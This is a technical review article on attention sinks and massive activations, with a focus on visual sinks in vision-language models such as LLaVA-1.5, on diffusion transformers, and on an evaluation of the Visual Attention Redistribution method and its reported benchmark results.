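# Visual attention sinks and high-norm tokens in vision-language models and diffusion transformers

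## Background: attention sinks, massive activations and the two kinds of model

A transformer is a neural network that handles its input as a sequence of tokens (pieces of words, or small squares of an image) and moves information between them through attention. In large language models, much of that attention goes to one or two tokens that mean very little, most often the first token of the text. A token that receives a large share of attention regardless of the query is called an attention sink. Sink tokens also tend to have massive activations, which are values far larger than all the others, in a few fixed positions of the token's internal vector. Researchers first worked out both phenomena in text models, and related ones appear in vision transformers, the networks that turn images into features. It is less clear how far the text findings apply to two newer kinds of model: vision-language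 models (VLMs), which take an image and answer in text, and diffusion transformers (DiTs), which generate images.

### Attention and the softmax

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer and the form of attention that most later models use. Every token has a hidden state, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that each layer updates. An attention head multiplies the hidden state of each token by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token *i*, the head takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token *j* and divides it by the square root of the key's length. The result is a score, or logit, $s_{ij}$. The softmax function turns the logits into weights, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

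$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j$$

A token's key therefore governs how much attention it receives, and its value governs what it passes on.

A layer runs many heads in parallel and adds their combined output to the hidden state. It then applies a feed-forward network to each token separately and adds that output too. Because layers only add to the hidden state, a very large value written by an early layer stays there until a later layer cancels it.

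Vision transformers and DiTs normally use two-way attention, in which every token can attend to every other. Language models use causal attention because they write text one token at a time. A mask sets the logits of later tokens to minus infinity, so each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

The softmax weights are all positive and sum to 1, so a head must distribute all of its attention even when no token matches the query. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the first layer of the language model Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe. Usually there is no apostrophe, and the head puts the weight on the beginning-of-sequence token, the marker that opens every text. That token's value vector is the shortest in the example, so the head writes almost nothing into the current token. The paper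 calls this an "approximate no-op". Spreading the weight evenly would instead write the average of all the values, which is mostly noise.

As an invented example, suppose a head attends to 576 image tokens, one with a logit of 8 and the other 575 with a logit of 0. Since $e^8 \approx 2981$ and $e^0 = 1$, the first token receives 2981/(2981 + 575), or about 84% of the attention, and each of the others receives about 0.03%. If that token's value vector is a twentieth as long as an ordinary one, its contribution to the output is 0.84 × 0.05, or about 0.04 of an ordinary value vector, compared with 0.84 if its value vector had the ordinary length. An attention map would show one image patch receiving most of the attention, even though that patch adds very little to the output.

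The attention a token receives and the information it passes on are thus separate quantities, and a claim about sinks needs to specify which one it concerns. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink as a token that receives very high attention but has little content. Researchers dispute whether sinks among image tokens contribute little, however, so it is safer to define a sink by attention alone and leave its contribution open.

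There is good experimental evidence that softmax causes attention sinks. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) trained small language models that differed only in how they computed attention. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. With softmax, 18.2% of heads had a sink. With sigmoid scores, which need not sum to 1, only 0.4% did, and the model predicted text no worse. When they divided the sigmoid scores by their sum, so that the scores again added up to 1, the share rose to 30.2%. In models with one billion parameters, switching from softmax to sigmoid cut the share from 45.1% to 2.5% and raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10.

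*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that, on an artificial task where the model must act only at a trigger token, any softmax model that does well must form a sink by attending strongly to the first token from every non-trigger position. ReLU attention, which lacks softmax's normalisation, solves the task with almost no weight on the first token. The proof does not extend to language modelling in general.

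### Text sinks and massive activations

The name "attention sink" comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023), which looked for a way to run language models on endless text with limited memory. The obvious method is to keep only the keys and values of recent tokens. This failed when Llama-2-13B was tested on a book of 65,000 tokens, with a perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token) of 5,158. Keeping the first four tokens as well as the latest 1,020 reduced perplexity to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks worked nearly as well, at 5.60, so their position mattered far more than their meaning.

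Xiao and colleagues attribute the position of sinks to the causal mask. Only the opening tokens are visible to nearly all the others, so they are the easiest to train as sinks. This part of the explanation cannot apply to models with two-way attention, where every token is equally visible, so something else must determine where any sinks form.

Here, a text sink is the text token that serves as a language model's main attention sink. Gu and colleagues found that in LLaMA3-8B, the first token's key is shorter than other keys but points in nearly the same direction as the queries of other tokens, and this alignment produces the high logits. Its value is also short. They then trained models in which every head had an extra learned key with a value of exactly zero. In 73% of heads the extra key became the sink, the first token stopped being one, and the loss did not change. When they fixed the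 extra value to a long vector instead, the sink moved back to the first token. The sink therefore works as a bias on the keys, absorbing surplus attention while adding little or nothing to the output. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (2026) reports the same shift in models of 124 million parameters, where spare attention goes to an empty "phantom" slot if one is available.

Barbero and colleagues argue that training reliably produces sinks because they protect against over-mixing. Each attention layer blends tokens together, and over many layers and long texts the hidden states grow too alike to be useful. A head can avoid this blending by attending to a sink. To test the idea, they changed "greatest" to "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B and tracked the effect on the other tokens. The effect spread much further when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token. They also predict more sinks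 in bigger models and after training on longer texts. In the LLaMA 3.1 family, the share of heads with a very strong sink rises from 46% in the 8-billion-parameter model to 78% in the 405-billion one, though three models are weak evidence of a trend. The test of text length is cleaner because they held the total amount of training text fixed. Small models trained on 128-token passages developed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer passages developed many.

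Massive activations are extremely large values in a model's hidden state, not in its attention weights. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), Mingjie Sun, Xinlei Chen and colleagues found them in a wide range of models. In LLaMA2-7B, the median magnitude in a middle layer is about 0.2 and the largest is above 2,600. A short sentence produces about 40,000 values per layer, of which at most four are massive. These occur in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. As a rough criterion, the researchers count an activation as massive if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. The few dimensions in which a language model's sink tokens have these values are its sink dimensions, which can be used to identify likely sinks without examining attention weights.

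In LLaMA2-7B, setting the massive activations to zero where they first appear makes perplexity infinite and cuts average accuracy on five tasks from 69% to 37%. Replacing them with their averages over other texts leaves accuracy almost unchanged (68.94% against 68.95%). The model therefore depends on these values, but they act like a bias term and hold no information about the particular text. This matters for interpreting later experiments on images, because zeroing alone would have suggested that the token stored vital information. Mingjie Sun and colleagues also found that the value vectors of sink tokens contribute nearly the same amount to every other token, so a sink's contribution can be a small constant rather than exactly zero.

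Shangwen Sun, Alfredo Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trace the route from massive activation to sink:

1. An early feed-forward block writes enormous values into a few channels of a token (a channel is another word for a dimension of the hidden state).
2. Later layers add to the hidden state without cancelling those values.
3. Before each attention layer, a normalisation step rescales the hidden state by its overall size. The giant channels dominate that size, so everything else shrinks to almost nothing, and different sink tokens end up as nearly the same vector.
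4. The head turns this near-constant vector into a near-constant key. Heads whose queries lie close to that key have a sink.

For the first step, *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that one fixed channel in the input to the early block controls whether a token develops massive activations.

The two phenomena can nevertheless occur separately. Shangwen Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models with different normalisation. In one variant, the largest activation fell from 3,818 to 92, while the share of heads with a sink fell only from 46% to 42% and perplexity stayed level. Massive activations in an image model therefore don't prove that it has attention sinks, so the two need to be measured separately.

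### High-norm tokens in vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into small squares and turns each into a patch token. Many vision transformers also have a class token, which summarises the whole image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced odd bright spots in the attention maps of several such models to high-norm tokens, also known as outlier tokens, whose hidden vectors have a much larger norm (length) than those of their neighbours. In the largest version of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, and 2.4% had one above 150. These high-norm tokens appeared around layer 15 of 40, after about a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes.

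These tokens sit on patches that closely resemble their neighbors, typically plain background. Darcet and colleagues trained linear classifiers, or probes, on single tokens to see what information they held. Probes identified a token's position in the image 41.7% of the time from an ordinary patch token and 22.8% of the time from a high-norm token. High-norm tokens held more information about the image as a whole. On a dataset of aircraft types, probes reached 79.1% accuracy from one high-norm token and 17.1% from one ordinary patch token. The researchers concluded that the model recycles redundant patches to store global information.

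Register tokens are extra learned tokens that have no image content and give the model a separate place to store information. Retraining the models with a few of these tokens eliminated the high-norm patches. DINOv2 improved a little at labelling the regions of an image and a lot at locating objects without supervision (from 35.3 to 55.4 on one benchmark), although the vision-and-text model OpenCLIP got slightly worse at locating objects. Researchers have since added registers to DiTs.

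Mingjie Sun and colleagues argue instead that registers act as constant biases, as massive activations do in language models. They found massive activations in two vision transformers, CLIP and DINOv2, but not in a third, MAE. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, the massive activations occurred in a single register token, which received most of the class token's attention. They then replaced every register, at every layer, with its average over 10,000 images. This removed all image-specific information from the registers, but classification accuracy stayed at 87.0%.

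The two findings are compatible. A probe tests what information can be decoded from a token, while replacing the token with the mean tests whether the model's output depends on that information. A high-norm token can therefore contain image information that the model doesn't use, at least for image classification, the only task the replacement test covered. Much of the disagreement about image sinks in VLMs is likewise between results about what information is present and results about what the model uses.

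Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) later showed, in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, that registers can be added without retraining. They found that fewer than ten neurons in one layer of OpenCLIP drive the high norms. Redirecting the activity of these neurons into one blank extra token removes the high norms from the image patches and leaves accuracy unchanged. Switching the neurons off lowers accuracy by about 20%, so the model does depend on having the outliers somewhere.

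### The parts of a vision-language model

A typical VLM has three parts. The vision encoder, a vision transformer, turns the image into patch tokens. The projector converts these tokens into vectors of the language model's input size. The language model then processes them in one sequence with the text.

LLaVA-1.5 (Liu, Li and colleagues, *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023) is a simple example of a vision-language model, and researchers studying sinks often test it, though it is no longer a strong model. Its encoder, a version of CLIP, cuts images of 336 × 336 pixels into squares of 14 × 14 pixels, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 image tokens. In the smaller version, the encoder has 24 layers, the projector is a two-layer network, and the language model, Vicuna-7B, has 32 layers (*From One-to-One to Many-to-Many*, 2026). In the 13-billion-parameter version, the projector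 expands each image token from 1,024 numbers to 5,120 (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). Training first tunes the projector to match images with captions, then tunes the model on questions and instructions about images.

The language model in a VLM is trained on text before it receives any images, so it already has a text sink and sink dimensions. Its attention is causal and the opening text comes before the image, so every image token can send surplus attention to the text sink. Su and colleagues nevertheless list a second kind of sink in these models, on uninformative image patches. An image token that acts as an attention sink inside a VLM is called a visual sink. It could in principle start as a high-norm token in the encoder, which uses two-way attention, or arise only inside the language model.

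### The parts of a diffusion transformer

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. In training, it receives an image mixed with random noise and predicts the noise, or something equivalent. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes it gradually, often over several dozen steps. The network also receives the step number, or timestep, which indicates how much noise is left. Peebles and Xie (2022), in *Scalable Diffusion Models with Transformers*, built such a network from transformer blocks and named it the diffusion transformer (DiT). DiTs and their variants are now a dominant family of generators, and nearly all large image and video models work on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, as *Generative Models* (2026) notes. For an image of 256 × 256 pixels, Peebles and Xie use a latent of 32 × 32 positions with four numbers each. Cutting this latent into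 2 × 2 squares gives 256 noisy patch tokens.

The tokens in a DiT attend to each other in both directions, so no opening token is uniquely visible to all the others. The whole network also runs again at every denoising step, on a cleaner input each time. Unlike a sink in a VLM's image, a sink in a DiT may therefore be present at one timestep and absent at another.

The timestep reaches the network through adaptive layer normalisation. Peebles and Xie compared four ways of feeding in the timestep and the class of image wanted, among them extra tokens and an extra attention layer, and this one worked best. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) sets out the procedure. The model adds the embeddings (learned vectors) of timestep and class, and a small network computes from the sum a scale γ, a shift β and a gate α, each with one number per channel. In the attention half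 of a block, with LN for ordinary normalisation, the hidden state *h* becomes

$$h' = h + \alpha \odot \mathrm{Attention}(\gamma \odot \mathrm{LN}(h) + \beta)$$

where ⊙ means multiplication channel by channel. The feed-forward half works the same way with its own three vectors. At the start of training all gates are zero, so each block passes its input through unchanged, which helps to keep training stable. The scale, shift and gate are the same for every token of an image. The timestep thus acts on whole channels, and massive activations, too, belong to particular channels.

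Text-to-image models also take a written prompt as input. In some, image tokens attend to the text through a separate cross-attention layer. Others use the multimodal DiT (MMDiT) design. *Scaling Diffusion Transformers Efficiently via μP* (2025) describes this design, in which text and image tokens have separate sets of weights but share one joint attention operation. In an MMDiT, a head's surplus attention could therefore go to a text token or an image token.

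### Measures of hallucination and image quality

A VLM hallucinates when its output text describes something the image does not show. Research on sinks repeatedly uses three benchmarks for hallucination.

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) scores free descriptions of images by comparing the objects they mention with human annotations, usually from the COCO photo collection, which labels 80 kinds of object. CHAIR-i is the fraction of mentioned objects that are absent from the image. CHAIR-s is the fraction of captions that mention at least one object that is absent from the image. Lower is better on both. A model can lower its score by writing less, so a fall in CHAIR means little without a check on caption length or on how many real objects the captions cover.

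POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation) consists of yes-or-no questions of the form "Is there a dog in the image?". Half the questions are about absent objects, which are chosen differently in each of three question sets: at random, from the most common objects, or adversarially, from objects that often appear with those in the picture. For the smaller LLaVA-1.5, Liu and colleagues report F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 87.3, 86.1 and 84.2 on the three sets. A model that always answers yes would score about 67. With baselines this high, gains of a point or two are common and hard to interpret.

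MMHal-Bench has 96 open questions about images. A language model, originally GPT-4, grades each answer from 0 to 6 against a reference, and answers below 3 count as hallucinated. The benchmark covers errors that the other two miss, such as wrong counts, colours and relations. With only 96 questions, one changed verdict moves the hallucination rate by about one percentage point.

For generated images the oldest of the usual measures is the Fréchet Inception distance (FID). It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through an image classifier, Inception, and compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the resulting features:

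$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r \Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower FID is better. FID evaluates whole sets of images and doesn't use the prompts, so an intervention can change every image and leave the score nearly unchanged.

CLIP-T measures how well an image fits its prompt, using the cosine similarity between CLIP's embeddings of the two. Higher is better. HPS-v2 (Human Preference Score, version 2) is a CLIP model trained further on people's choices between images for the same prompt, so it estimates which image a person would prefer. GenEval runs an object detector on each generated image to check for the requested objects in the right number, colour and position, and reports the share of images that pass. If the prompt asks for two dogs and the image shows one, the image fails GenEval but might still score well on CLIP-T.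 Blur, texture and style have almost no effect on the GenEval result.

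## The view that visual sinks waste attention

Text tokens in a VLM get information from the image by attending to image tokens, so attention to a patch unrelated to the question seems wasted. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed case for this view in *See What You Are Told*. They argue that visual sinks contribute almost nothing to a model's answers, and that the model answers better when the attention they receive is redirected to the rest of the image.

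### The same patches for every word

Kang and colleagues mapped how much attention individual text tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B gave to each image token. For the word "bird", much of the attention went to the bird, but a few unrelated patches also received high weights, and these were in the same places for every word. In one picture, the same patches stood out for "knife" and "cup". This happened with words in both the question and the model's reply. Because the positions did not depend on the text, the researchers looked for the cause in the image tokens.

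Other groups have observed the same thing. *VisiPruner* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that in the early layers of LLaVA-1.5, questions about a dog's colour and about scooters drew attention to the same regions. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (Dengjia Zhang, Alexander Martin and colleagues, 2026) compared the visual sinks in late layers of newer VLMs before and after replacing the question with a generic prompt. The overlap (tokens in both sets divided by tokens in either) was between 0.73 and 0.92.

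But the effect varies with depth. According to *SAGE* (2026), attention in the early and final layers falls on nearly the same regions for every prompt, while attention in the middle layers changes with the prompt. Fan and colleagues' attention maps show the same pattern. A VLM with strong visual sinks can therefore still have layers in which attention depends on the prompt.

### The sink-dimension score

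The language model inside LLaVA-1.5-7B descends from LLaMA-2, whose text sinks have massive activations in dimensions 1415 and 2533. Kang and colleagues found that the irrelevant image tokens have massive activations in the same two dimensions and that relevant image tokens do not. They turned this into a score. For a hidden state *x* with *D* dimensions, of which a small set *S* are sink dimensions, the score is

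$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in S} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

The denominator is the root mean square of the hidden state, a measure of how large its values typically are. In an example from Kang and colleagues, a relevant image token scores 5.8, while an irrelevant one and the beginning-of-sequence token both score above 50.

The score cannot exceed the square root of *D*, which is 64 for the 4,096 dimensions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. The squared score divided by *D* is the share of the vector's squared length that lies in the largest sink dimension. A score of 5.8 corresponds to less than 1%, a score of 20 to about 10%, and a score of 50 to about 61%.

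To choose a threshold, the researchers took 100 questions from MME, a broad benchmark of perception and reasoning, and plotted each image token's score against the attention it received. The image tokens with high attention fell into two clearly separate groups, one with low scores and one with high scores. The researchers set the threshold between them, so any token with a score of 20 or more counts as a sink.

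Unlike a definition based on attention, this one includes some image tokens that score above 20 but receive little attention. Kang and colleagues disregard these tokens, reasoning that they have little influence. The score also identifies text sinks, which becomes important when Kang and colleagues redistribute attention.

The sink dimensions depend on the language model. They are 2100 and 4743 in LLaVA-1.5-13B, 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B, and only 3584 in InternVL2-8B. In each model, the image tokens share these dimensions with the text sink. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the massive activations appear in layer 2, and the visual sinks persist to the last layer, much as text sinks do. Kang and colleagues infer that the VLM inherits the mechanism from its language model, but leave open how particular image tokens trigger it.

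The score won't find every visual sink. In Gemma-4 models, Dengjia Zhang and colleagues found visual sinks whose hidden states are not unusually large, and they identify sinks by the direction of their keys instead.

Kang and colleagues also say that visual sinks lie mostly in the background, which would suggest that attention to them is wasted. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 90.5% of visual sinks lie outside the labelled objects in the Pascal-VOC photo collection, and 93.7% in COCO. The figures for all image tokens are 82.9% and 90.5%, because most of the area in these photos is background. Visual sinks therefore fall on labelled objects a little over half as often as the average image token in Pascal-VOC, and about two-thirds as often in COCO. This tendency is real but not strong, and a patch outside the labelled objects can still matter to a question about the scene.

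### Do visual sinks affect the answer?

Kang and colleagues ran two tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B, both with POPE, the benchmark of yes-or-no questions about objects. In the first, they masked attention from text tokens to visual sinks by setting the logits to minus infinity, so that text tokens received nothing directly from the sinks. Performance hardly changed, but it fell sharply when, as a control, they masked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens in each layer.

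The paper acknowledges two weaknesses. Forcing attention weights to zero puts the model in a state that did not occur in training. The random tokens also change from layer to layer, while the visual sinks stay mostly the same, so the two conditions differ in more than which tokens they remove. In addition, the mask blocks only the direct route, so image tokens later in the sequence can still attend to a sink and pass on what they receive.

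A harmless mask is stronger evidence that the masked tokens are unimportant in some layers than in others. In the first two layers of LLaVA-1.5, Fan and colleagues masked the 10% of image tokens with the most attention and saw almost no change. But masking either half of the image in those layers lowered the average score on four benchmarks by at most 0.2 points, so nearly any mask is harmless there. In layers 9 to 15, masking the top 10% cut accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, from 61.95 to 54.09, while masking the bottom 10% left it at 61.93. Some highly attended tokens in the middle layers are clearly important. A stricter control would compare visual sinks with other image tokens that receive equally high attention in the same layers.

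For the contribution test, Kang and colleagues measured how much each image token adds to the hidden state of a text token. For text token *i* and image token *j*, the quantity is

$$\lVert a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV} \rVert$$

where $W_{OV}$ combines the head's value matrix with the matrix that writes the result back into the hidden state. It thus takes account of both the attention a token receives and the size of what it passes on. Visual sinks contributed much less than the average image token. Fan and colleagues found the likely reason in LLaVA-1.5: the value vectors of visual sinks are much smaller than those of other image tokens.

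The average is flawed because it includes high-scoring tokens that receive little attention, which would contribute little in any case. Dengjia Zhang and colleagues avoid this by counting only image tokens that receive at least 100 times the attention they would get if it were spread evenly over the image. In four newer VLMs, these tokens held 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output. In Gemma-4 models, however, visual sinks supplied most of the output in the layers where they appeared.

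There is good evidence that visual sinks add little in most of the models tested. Calling their attention wasted also assumes that it would otherwise do something useful. Fan and colleagues removed the visual sinks from one LLaVA-1.5 example and tracked where the attention went. The visual sinks had held 0.053 of the attention. The text sinks gained 0.051, and almost none went to the rest of the image. Getting a model to use this attention on informative patches therefore requires deliberately redirecting it there.

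### How Visual Attention Redistribution works

Kang and colleagues do this with a method they call Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR). They treat attention on sinks as an "attention budget", which a conference poster by Kang and colleagues describes as free. VAR needs no training and changes only attention weights while the model runs. It applies to every text token, in the question and in the answer, and in every layer except the last:

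1. Discard each head that gives less than 0.2 of its attention to image tokens.
2. For each remaining head, divide the attention on non-sink image tokens by the attention on all image tokens. This is the non-sink ratio. Keep the head only if the ratio is at least ρ, a threshold chosen in advance. Kang and colleagues call the heads that pass "image-centric".
3. In the heads that pass, take a fraction *p* = 0.6 of the attention on every sink, text sinks included.
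4. Share the total among the non-sink image tokens, in proportion to the attention each already has.

If Ω is the budget collected in step 3 and *V* is the set of non-sink image tokens, each token *j* in *V* receives the new weight

$$a'_{ij} = a_{ij} + \Omega \, \frac{a_{ij}}{\sum_{k \in V} a_{ik}}$$

The weights still add up to 1. The weight on every non-sink image token grows by the same factor, so VAR amplifies the existing differences among them. If the head attends to the wrong object, VAR strengthens that attention too.

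For example, suppose a head gives 0.50 of its attention to the text sink, 0.20 to visual sinks, 0.25 to other image tokens and 0.05 to other text. Image tokens together receive 0.45, so the head passes step 1. Its non-sink ratio is 0.25/0.45, or about 0.56. If that is high enough to pass step 2, the budget is 0.6 × (0.50 + 0.20) = 0.42.

| | Before | Change | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text sink | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0.20 |
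| Visual sinks | 0.20 | −0.12 | 0.08 |
| Other image tokens | 0.25 | +0.42 | 0.67 |
| Other text tokens | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The other image tokens now have nearly 2.7 times as much attention as before. Of the 0.42 that moved, 0.30 came from the text sink and only 0.12 from the visual sinks.

The non-sink ratio seems to identify heads that matter for reading the image. When Kang and colleagues blocked the path from image tokens to text tokens in the image-centric heads, POPE performance fell further than when they blocked it in randomly chosen heads. Blocking it in the heads that were not selected made little difference. The number of selected heads also varied with the word being generated. When LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote about a Subway restaurant, more heads were selected for "Sub", which had to come from the image, than for "in", which could be predicted from the question.

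### Results

Kang and colleagues tested VAR on six VLMs and 16 benchmarks, and it improved every result they report. On hallucination, where lower is better for CHAIR-S and the MMHal rate, they obtained these figures:

| Model | CHAIR-S | POPE accuracy | MMHal score | MMHal hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.0 → 43.2 | 84.76 → 85.87 | 2.36 → 4.26 | 51.0 → 45.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 20.6 → 17.3 | 85.47 → 86.58 | 2.42 → 4.38 | 44.3 → 42.7 |
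| LLaVA-1.5-HD-13B | 42.9 → 40.6 | 85.0 → 87.9 | 2.35 → 4.15 | 43.7 → 43.1 |
| VILA-13B | 31.0 → 29.7 | 83.58 → 85.4 | 2.40 → 4.19 | 44.7 → 42.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 30.5 → 30.1 | 87.5 → 88.2 | 2.41 → 4.09 | 44.1 → 43.5 |
| InternVL2-8B | 32.4 → 31.8 | 87.8 → 88.6 | 2.45 → 4.17 | 43.9 → 42.7 |

The CHAIR and POPE gains are consistent but small, and smallest in the two newest models, Qwen2-VL and InternVL2. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the share of captions with an invented object fell by only 0.4 points. The results don't include error ranges. They also omit caption lengths and counts of the real objects mentioned, so shorter captions could explain part of the CHAIR gains.

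The MMHal scores rise far more, by between 70% and 81%, but they are inconsistent with the hallucination rates reported next to them. For LLaVA-1.5-13B with VAR, 42.7% of answers are hallucinations, meaning a grade of 2 or lower. Even if all of those received a 2 and all other answers received the top grade of 6, the average would be 0.427 × 2 + 0.573 × 6, or about 4.29, but the reported average is 4.38. The figures for LLaVA-1.5-7B are impossible for the same reason (4.26 against a maximum of about 4.20), and the averages for the other four models are within 0.2 of the maximum. The grading must have differed from the benchmark's usual procedure. The hallucination rate is safer to rely on, and it fell by less than two percentage points in five of the six models and by 5.9 in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

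Gains elsewhere were uneven. With VAR, LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, which uses questions blind people asked about their own photographs, but only from 78.5 to 78.6 on the standard question-answering benchmark VQAv2. The 7B model with VAR slightly outscored the unmodified 13-billion-parameter model on GQA, VizWiz and MME. On MMVP, a set of 150 image pairs that the CLIP encoder finds hard to tell apart, its score rose from 5 pairs (3.33%) to 14 (9.33%).

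Visual contrastive decoding, a different technique, raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score from 85.9 to 87.3, while VAR alone raised it to 86.5. Using both brought the score to 87.6. Visual contrastive decoding requires extra computation because it compares the model's output for the real image with its output for a distorted one.

Kang and colleagues set the threshold ρ to 0.8 for general questions, 0.5 for hallucination tests and 0.9 for tasks that test visual perception closely. They suggest that avoiding hallucination may require more focus on the image, and so editing more heads. The method would edit the head in the worked example, which has a ratio of 0.56, in a hallucination test but not in the other two. They chose the settings on a random tenth of the same benchmarks that they later reported in full, because most had no separate tuning data. This probably inflates the results a little,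 though they also found that any ρ of 0.5 or more gave some improvement, as did several values of *p*.

VAR did less well in an outside test. In *RAVE*, Leng, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a LLaVA-type VLM built on the language model Mistral-7B, identified its sink dimensions again and applied VAR with its default settings. The average score over nine benchmarks fell from 29.82 without VAR to 29.55 with it. Two scores rose and seven fell, mostly by less than a point. This was not a direct replication, because the benchmarks mainly cover reasoning and reading text in images, with none devoted to hallucination, and the base model was weak. Leng and colleagues were also comparing VAR with their own method. Still, the result suggests that VAR's improvements do not automatically carry over to a new model.

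### Which sinks supplied the attention

In one ablation of VAR on LLaVA-1.5-7B, Kang and colleagues skipped the head selection and moved attention in every head. The model could no longer produce answers, and its scores on POPE, MME and the open-ended benchmark MM-Vet all dropped to 0. Attention on sinks therefore can't, in general, be moved without harm. If many heads use a sink to write almost nothing into the current token, moving 60% of that attention onto image tokens makes them write image content where none belongs. Kang and colleagues similarly suggest that the edit disrupts heads whose function has nothing to do with the image.

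In the other ablation, they kept the head selection but changed where the attention went:

| Destination of the moved attention | POPE accuracy | MME | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 84.8 | 1495.5 | 31.1 |
| Text tokens only | 70.0 | 1497.3 | 26.7 |
| Image and text tokens | 85.3 | 1503.9 | 33.5 |
| Image tokens only (VAR) | 85.9 | 1513.8 | 33.7 |

Where the attention goes matters, and image tokens are the best choice. But all three versions take attention from text sinks and visual sinks together. Kang and colleagues did not test taking it only from visual sinks or only from the text sink, so the gains do not establish that visual sinks were the problem. The gains could equally come from giving the image more attention overall, at the expense of a text sink that often holds most of the attention.

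The head selection makes this second reading more likely. VAR edits only heads with a high non-sink ratio, where visual sinks take a small part of the image attention. At ρ = 0.9, they take at most a tenth of it. In a head like the one in the example, with 0.50 of the attention on the text sink and 0.45 on the image, visual sinks could hold at most 0.045 and would supply 0.027 of a budget of 0.327, about 8%. This limit rises to about 15% at ρ = 0.8 and 31% at ρ = 0.5. VAR does not edit the heads where visual sinks absorb most of the image attention, which are the clearest cases of supposed waste.

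Dengjia Zhang and colleagues ran a cleaner test. In Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B, they took attention only from visual sinks and spread it over the other image tokens in proportion to their existing weights. They did this while the model processed the prompt, in one version for all heads and in another only for heads with more than half their attention on the image. They used the V\* benchmark, which has questions about small objects in large pictures and labels each object's location, so they could check whether the relevant patches gained attention. Attention on the object rose by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B and doubled or tripled in InternVL3.5-8B, but accuracy stayed flat in both models with both versions.

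This is evidence against the idea that visual sinks take attention needed by the relevant patches, at least for questions about small details. It may not hold for hallucination, which V\* does not measure, or for older models such as LLaVA-1.5. Editing all heads also did not cause the collapse that VAR caused without head selection. The models and settings differ, but the contrast suggests that losing attention on the text sink caused the collapse in LLaVA-1.5.

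## The view that visual sinks are an idle bias

Kang and colleagues treat the attention on visual sinks as attention that could go to the rest of the image. Dengjia Zhang and colleagues agree that most visual sinks add little to the answer, but argue that without them this attention would go back to the text sink instead, so they call it "borrowed". In their account, a visual sink's key points in the same direction as the text sink's key, so the visual sink acts as a second text sink and absorbs attention that a head does not need.

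### Which image tokens count

The researchers tested ten VLMs from four families (Qwen3-VL, InternVL, Pixtral and Gemma-4), mainly on V\*, a benchmark of questions about small objects. They measured attention from the question, averaged over heads. A token counts as a visual sink at a given layer if it receives at least 100 times an even share of the attention within the image and lies outside V\*'s bounding box for the queried object. A V\* picture is about 3,300 tokens in Qwen3-VL, so the threshold there is about 3% of the attention within the image.

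Some patches receive heavy attention because the question is about them, and the box excludes these. This matters most in models with weak sinks, such as InternVL3-8B, where 85% of the tokens above the threshold lie on the queried object.

Seven of the ten models are "sink-bearing", meaning that visual sinks hold more than 15% of the attention within the image at the layer where they are strongest. In these seven, an average of one to five tokens per image hold between 24% and 81% of the attention within the image at that layer. Whether a VLM has strong sinks depends largely on its language model.

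*Hawkeye* (2026), which trained Qwen3-VL models to read illegible text in video frames, measured something similar in the models before that training. Two or three patches without content received 41% of the attention on the image in the 4-billion-parameter model and 32% in the 8-billion-parameter one. In the median frame, one of these patches received the most attention for at least 98% of the generated tokens.

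### Detecting sinks by the direction of their keys

In text models, the first token becomes a sink because its key lies close in direction to the queries of other tokens, as Gu and colleagues found. If image tokens become sinks in the same way, their keys should point in the same direction as the text sink's key. Dengjia Zhang and colleagues measured this with a centred cosine:

$$\tilde{c}_j = \frac{(k_j - \bar{k}) \cdot (k_t - \bar{k})}{\lVert k_j - \bar{k} \rVert \, \lVert k_t - \bar{k} \rVert}$$

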